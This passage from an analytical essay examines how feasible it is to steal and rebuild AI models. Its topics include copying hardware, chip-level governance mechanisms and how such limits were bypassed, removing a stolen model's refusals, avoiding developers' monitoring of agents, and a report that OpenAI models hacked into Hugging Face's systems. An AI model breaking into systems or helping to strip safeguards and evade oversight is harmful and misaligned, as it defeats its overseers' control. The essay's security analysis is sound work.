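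Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, because what the machine has learned is lost when the hardware fails. Kleiner notes that the term could mean an ordinary computation that outsiders don't fully know, which someone with good enough instruments could still copy. It could also mean that the machine uses physical effects that no digital computer can reproduce. The difference hardly matters to a thief if measuring the machine would cost more than training a new one.

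*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) shows the effect on a small scale. Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, scoring each candidate by how well it performed on the real hardware. The final circuit distinguished a high tone from a low one with remarkably few parts. But it depended on physical details of the spot where it evolved, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. Further evolution in the new place restored its performance.

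The owner of a mortal machine can pass on its knowledge by distillation, which means having another machine imitate its answers. Hinton calls this "slow and painful". A thief who took the machine could do the same, and the owner would lose the knowledge stored in it, since there would be no backup.

No leading AI system works this way. Hinton himself says the standard method of training digital networks scales much better than anything yet found for analogue hardware, and digital copies can pool what they learn. Noise is another difficulty, according to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), which tests one of Hinton's training methods in a form that might suit such hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) nevertheless argues that artificial general intelligence may require hardware and software that can't be separated. If so, copying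 a file wouldn't be enough to steal such a system, but this doesn't apply to any system that someone might want to steal today.

### Copying a bomber

When the model is separate from the machine, copying the hardware matters to a holder who has the weights but can't buy the chips. Two military cases suggest that how hard the hardware is to copy depends on the holder's own industry.

In 1944, several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, which was neutral in the war against Japan and kept them. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to duplicate the B-29 as quickly as possible. Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart, flew another, and left a third whole for reference. About 900 factories and institutes took part, and they finished the design work and 105,000 drawings within a year. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built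 847 of them by 1952.

Even with complete examples, the engineers had to redesign a good deal. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that didn't match the American sheets, so the engineers had to recalculate parts of the structure and accept smaller safety margins. Factories had to learn to make new alloys. Even so, the prototype weighed only 340 kilograms more than a B-29, or less than 1%.

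The Tu-4 used an engine that Soviet industry already had, rather than a copy of the bombers' engine. It was descended from an American engine that the Soviets had built under licence since the 1930s. A country without that industry could have had the same three bombers and still failed to build a copy that flew.

Tupolev also left out the American identification system, which a bomber uses to signal to its own side that it is friendly. It would have been useless to Soviet air defences, so the Tu-4 had a different one. Engineers who can rebuild a whole machine can also leave parts out, and a safety feature that does nothing for them would be an obvious part to omit.

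### Why later machines are harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that latecomers no longer have an advantage in developing advanced weapons. They write that scholars of international relations have generally assumed such an advantage, because latecomers can use the leaders' research without paying for it. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighters, despite globalisation, reverse engineering and cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute this change to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons.

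A simplified calculation shows why complexity matters so much. Suppose a machine works only if every vital part works, and each part is good 99.9% of the time:

with 100 parts: 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%

with 1,000 parts: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

with 10,000 parts: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005%

Parts good enough for a simple machine can be useless in a complicated one. Copying the complicated machine therefore requires much better manufacturing, which owning a finished example doesn't provide. Gilli and Gilli note in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Small flaws can also combine, and Gilli and Gilli wrote in War on the Rocks that a very minor imperfection can make a whole aircraft fail or expose it to enemy radar.

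They accept that stolen information can be useful. In The Washington Post, they cite engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft who estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. A country that has reached this stage by itself might gain a great deal from learning how to make one particular material. Stolen secrets therefore help most when the thief already nearly has the technology.

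Some of their evidence is now dated. They wrote in 2019 that China had failed to produce the reliable, powerful engines its carrier aircraft needed, but in November 2025 China commissioned a carrier whose J-15 fighters reportedly have Chinese engines. The J-15 is also an example of copying. China developed it with the help of an unfinished Soviet prototype bought from Ukraine in the early 2000s, and it first flew in 2009. Imitation eventually worked, but it took roughly two decades with a physical example in hand, compared with less than three years for the Tu-4's first flight.

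This argument applies to the chips, and even more to the machines that make them. It doesn't make a model harder to copy, because a weights file has no parts to manufacture.

### Copying the machine that makes chips

Chipmakers print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape* explains that older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, each one costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and ASML worked on them for nearly two decades before their commercial use in 2019. ASML has never sold one to China.

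In December 2025, Reuters reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Daily Sabah republished the report as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), and TechSpot summarised it in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished the machine in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The team used parts salvaged from older ASML machines, and its optics lagged behind ASML's. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

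Unlike Tupolev, these builders had people who had worked on the original, but they lacked the complete example he had. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check how well the machine works, but ASML's chief executive had said as recently as that April that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

Later news is consistent with a prototype that works but is still far from factory use. A July 2026 Reuters report on Euronext's website says that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. It says the EUV prototype is still years from production. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

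That month, the Chinese company Landau Flint showed an EUV light source, one of the machine's main components, at a trade fair in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that staff at the fair expected series production to take another three to five years. The company's low-power model produces a little over 15 watts and can run for more than 100 hours, while commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for much longer.

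Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, expects this last stage to be the hardest. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he says China could build a single working machine but is unlikely to have one fit for mass production within the next decade. The machine has more than 100,000 components, and the masks and chemicals used with it must also be compatible. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated the older technology, never managed to make one.

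So far, the project supports Gilli and Gilli's claim that imitation is difficult, but not their claim that it no longer saves time. If the prototype makes working chips in 2030, it will have taken about five years from first light. ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype in 2001 to commercial production. The comparison favors the Chinese team because commercial production is a higher standard than working chips. But even with another five years of work after 2030, the team would have taken about ten years, still far less than ASML.

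China can run a stolen model without making the most advanced chips. The Korea Herald puts most of China's advanced production at around 7 nanometres, which its chipmakers reach by printing several times with older machines. This is expensive, and the resulting chips are behind the best. Kwang and Lee report that the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025 performed like one in a three-year-old flagship phone. A large model would run on such chips more slowly and at a higher cost. The shortage of advanced chips is a much bigger obstacle for a developer who wants to train a successor.

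### Safety features in the chip

Some researchers want to put safety features into AI chips. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues described two such features in RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). With "offline licensing", a chip stops working after a certain amount of use unless its owner gets a new licence. With a "fixed set", a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small group of other chips, so that nobody can connect thousands of them to train a large model.

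*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), often shortened to FlexHEG, proposes a more adaptable design. A second processor would check the AI chip's activity against a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and these rules could change over time. A sealed enclosure would surround both and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Nobody has yet used the design at large scale.

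The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require only that exported AI chips have a way of verifying their location. That would make smuggling harder, but it would not stop anyone from removing a model's refusals.

None of these features is part of the weights, so a holder of a plain file can avoid them by using other chips, many of which are on the market. Of the ten AI chips Clifford and colleagues compared, only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had even a trusted execution environment, let alone anything like FlexHEG. If every manufacturer added usage limits tomorrow, the chips already sold would still keep working for years. Running K3 takes 32 H100s, which a company could buy second-hand, while training a model like it would take 5,000 H100s about three and a half months. Limits on new chips would therefore hinder building a successor long before they hindered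 using a stolen copy.

Only a state or a very large company could make unrestricted chips. Making them requires a design and a factory willing to produce it, and most of the world's advanced capacity belongs to a few firms that American export rules can cover. A state with its own factories can leave the limits out of its design, as Tupolev left out the American identification system, without needing to understand how the original feature worked or how to defeat it.

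However, the holder has to defeat the captured device's protection if the readable weights exist only inside it or if no other chips are available. Extracting the weights from one device is enough, because they will then run on any ordinary chip. But if the protection is a usage limit, the holder has to remove it from every chip they want to use.

Suppose removing a limit takes a specialist one week and $5,000 per chip (both figures are invented). Removing it from the 32 chips needed to run K3 would take one specialist about seven months and cost $160,000. Removing it from the 5,000 chips needed to train a successor would take one specialist about 100 years and cost $25 million. A company that could find and hire 200 specialists could finish in six months. But if one of them discovered a flaw in the software that all the chips share, the cost for the remaining chips could fall to almost nothing.

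A simpler limit has already been bypassed. In 2021, NVIDIA began selling graphics cards that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Miners could still look for earlier cards without the limit. Within weeks of the first restricted card's release, NVIDIA accidentally published software that switched the limit off on some machines, and in May 2022 a mining company announced that it could remove the limit completely. This is weak evidence of how long a purpose-built limit would last, because NVIDIA designed this one to steer customers, did not put it in a sealed enclosure, and did not expect a state to attack it.

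Banks have used tamper-resistant devices for decades to guard their secret keys. Some erase the keys when anyone opens the case. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers showed that they could extract keys from an IBM model through its software, without opening the case. An enclosure around an AI chip would also need secure software, which would be far more complicated than the software in a bank's device.

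A public contest could show how much protection such a device gives. A chipmaker and an AI developer would build several dozen devices with the best protection they have, and load them with an unreleased model that contains no dangerous knowledge. They would give several outside teams ten devices each and a year to attack them by any method. Some teams would have $100,000 to spend and others $10 million. Each team would try to produce a weights file that runs on ordinary chips and scores as well as the original. As a separate task, it would try to remove a usage limit from all ten devices. The organisers would publish the costs and keep the methods private.

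If even the teams with $10 million failed to extract the weights, someone who captured such a device could use the model only under its owner's rules, and would have to build an equivalent some other way. If a team with $100,000 succeeded, a captured device would be worth nearly as much as a plain weights file. If defeating the usage limit cost nearly as much on the tenth device as on the first, limits of this kind could hold back a large training run even after someone had learned to defeat them.

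## Whether a captured system can help build its replacement

Unlike the captured B-29 that Tupolev's engineers copied, a captured AI system might do some of the work of building another, because it can write software and run experiments.

A captured system could help build its replacement, which weakens the view that a copy lets its holder use a system but not build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training recipe is worth little without engineers who can carry it out, but a capable copy could do part of those engineers' work. Banerjee sees this as a main reason to steal a model that its developer uses only internally, and thinks such a theft could help a lagging country overtake its rivals.

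Retraining a copy of the system is much easier than building a new one, so only some holders would want its help building a replacement. One might need knowledge that the developer left out of the training data, and another might want to produce successors. A third might have a device that answers questions about programming but keeps the system's weights locked.

### The steps, and what each still requires

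| Step | What the captured system could do | What the holder must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Run the copy | Nothing until it is running | Chips and someone to set up the software |
| Write the training code | Most of the writing and testing | Someone who can tell whether it is right |
| Prepare the data | Write programs that collect and filter text, and produce practice problems | The raw text and a decision about what to keep |
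| Experiment on small models | Run the experiments and compare the results | Chips, and a judgement about which results will hold at full size |
| Pretrain the new model | Watch for faults and diagnose crashes | Thousands of chips for months, and decisions about when to go back and change course |
| Post-train and test it | Write examples and grade answers | More chips and a choice of what the model should do |

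The new model would never have had the original's safety features, because the holder would choose its pretraining data and skip the stage that teaches refusals. If the copy wrote the training examples, the holder would want to remove the copy's refusals first so that none ended up in the examples.

The copy's refusals probably wouldn't hinder the engineering, because code for training a language model looks much the same whether or not the finished model will refuse dangerous requests.

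### What the developers report

AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

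In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

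In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did more than 90% at the "collaborates" level or above. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it.

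OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. Ghaffary reports that, in an early September update on that work, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

Anthropic's figures all come from Claude working for people who already know how to build advanced AI systems. An Anthropic engineer supervising Claude can often tell when a training run is going wrong, but a thief's staff might not, so the 26% figure doesn't show how much of the work Claude could lead for them.

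### Tasks with a score

AI systems do best when they can measure their own progress. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

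Systems have also become good at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a paper's results when given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later. This task is easier than most of the rebuilding projects of 2020 to 2025, whose teams had to write the code or collect the data themselves.

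*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests that come closer to building a model. In PostTrainBench, an agent (an AI system that works through a long task by itself) has a fixed time to post-train a small language model. In another, agents search for faster ways to train a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and the company that ran the test reports that they beat its human baseline. None of the listed tests requires an agent to build a large general model from raw text.

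In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. This is closer to a system building its replacement. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published on the models' testing and safety doesn't mention it.

Agents could also help with the breakdowns that interrupt large training runs, like those Meta's team had with OPT. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. But Anthropic estimates that having Claude review every change to its code would have prevented only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

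### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research when nobody had defined success in advance. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and credit for renting chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

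The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work. The team repeated one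 of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

This evidence is independent, but it comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of leading AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score, a gap that matters more for rebuilding than these other limits.

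Anthropic's own experiment had a more favourable result. Its agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem for which people had already written a scoring method. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

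Someone rebuilding a system would face the same difficulty. They could score each small model against the captured system, and agents might improve those scores quickly. But they would then have to choose which improvements to trust in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, which takes the kind of judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked.

### Why better models don't yet make progress self-sustaining

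If a model speeds up AI research, its successor arrives sooner and may speed up research even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The condition is:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

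They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on ability at about 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch AI's general index rise with computing power. The effect of ability on research must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

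To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach that threshold.

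Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold, but they think the effect has been growing.

They identify several things that could limit the feedback, including a shortage of chips for experiments. They cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that proportion, a holder who spent $27 million pretraining a model like Kimi K3 would spend about $270 million on computing in total. The holder could probably spend much less, because OpenAI was looking for new methods, while the holder can already see a working architecture in the captured weights. Even with better engineers, though, the holder would still need to run some experiments.

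Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. A captured system that replaced every researcher for free would therefore save at most about a third of that cost. It would help most where money isn't enough to hire skilled researchers, for example in a country that has chips but can't attract people who have trained large models.

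### The developer moves on

A holder would also struggle to overtake the developer, which has the same system and far more chips to run it on. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Raj. If a stolen model makes research five times faster, as in Banerjee's example, a developer already using it gets the same speedup. The holder might overtake other rivals but would still be behind the developer.

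A stolen copy would also fall behind newer models. Anthropic says the length of task a model can complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take a person 12 hours. If the trend held, the best models a year later would handle tasks of 12 × 2³ = 96 hours, while a stolen copy of Opus 4.6 would still manage about 12. The copy would also lack any research published after its training, unless the holder supplied it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, so an old copy might recommend methods that everyone else has dropped.

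Running agents is expensive at the developer's scale but affordable for a single project. At Hyperstack's rate, running K3 for six months would cost about $280,000, roughly 1% of its estimated pretraining cost, and one installation can serve several agents at once. The experiments and the final run would cost more.

### A holder who only wants to draw level

These objections matter much less if the holder only wants an equivalent of the captured system. The holder doesn't need to match anything the developer builds after the theft, and doesn't need self-sustaining progress, since one successful round of building would be enough.

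The holder also starts with a better assistant than the developer had, because developers have to build each model with the help of earlier, usually weaker ones. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, the cost of pretraining an equivalent of K3 would also fall from $27 million to about $3.4 million after two years.

But waiting also makes the project less worthwhile, because someone will probably have published an equally good model by then. Rebuilding makes most sense for a holder who wants an ability that free models are slow to match, or who can't rely on other people's releases.

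Much of this help is also available to people who haven't captured anything. Kirgis and colleagues paid for access to Claude, and anyone can download an open-weight model to write training code. Closed developers' terms of service are hard to enforce here, because a request for ordinary training code may not reveal its purpose. The captured system is more useful as an engineer only to the extent that its holder needs to avoid a developer's monitoring or that it is better than these alternatives, and an unreleased model could be much better.

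A thief who avoided the monitoring would have to build a similar monitor or accept whatever mistakes and damage the agents caused. Anthropic checks every action its agents take on its most-used internal platform before they carry it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

### Novices with a capable copy

The clearest proof that a copy can supply the ability to build would be if people who had never trained a large model used the copy to build a new one as good. Kimi K2.5 would suit this test because its weights are public and pretraining an equivalent would cost about $8 million. Two teams of good programmers without that experience would get the same chips, raw text and general research papers, but not Moonshot's account of how it built K2.5. One team could use K2.5 as an engineer, and the other would work without AI. Neither could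 train its model on K2.5's answers, because that would test distillation instead. A third team, of people who had trained large models before, would also work without AI, to show how much experience helps.

If the novices with K2.5 matched it for about what the experienced team spent, and the other novices failed, the copy would have supplied the know-how they lacked. If both novice teams failed and the experienced team succeeded, a thief with a system that capable would still need to recruit people who had done the work before.
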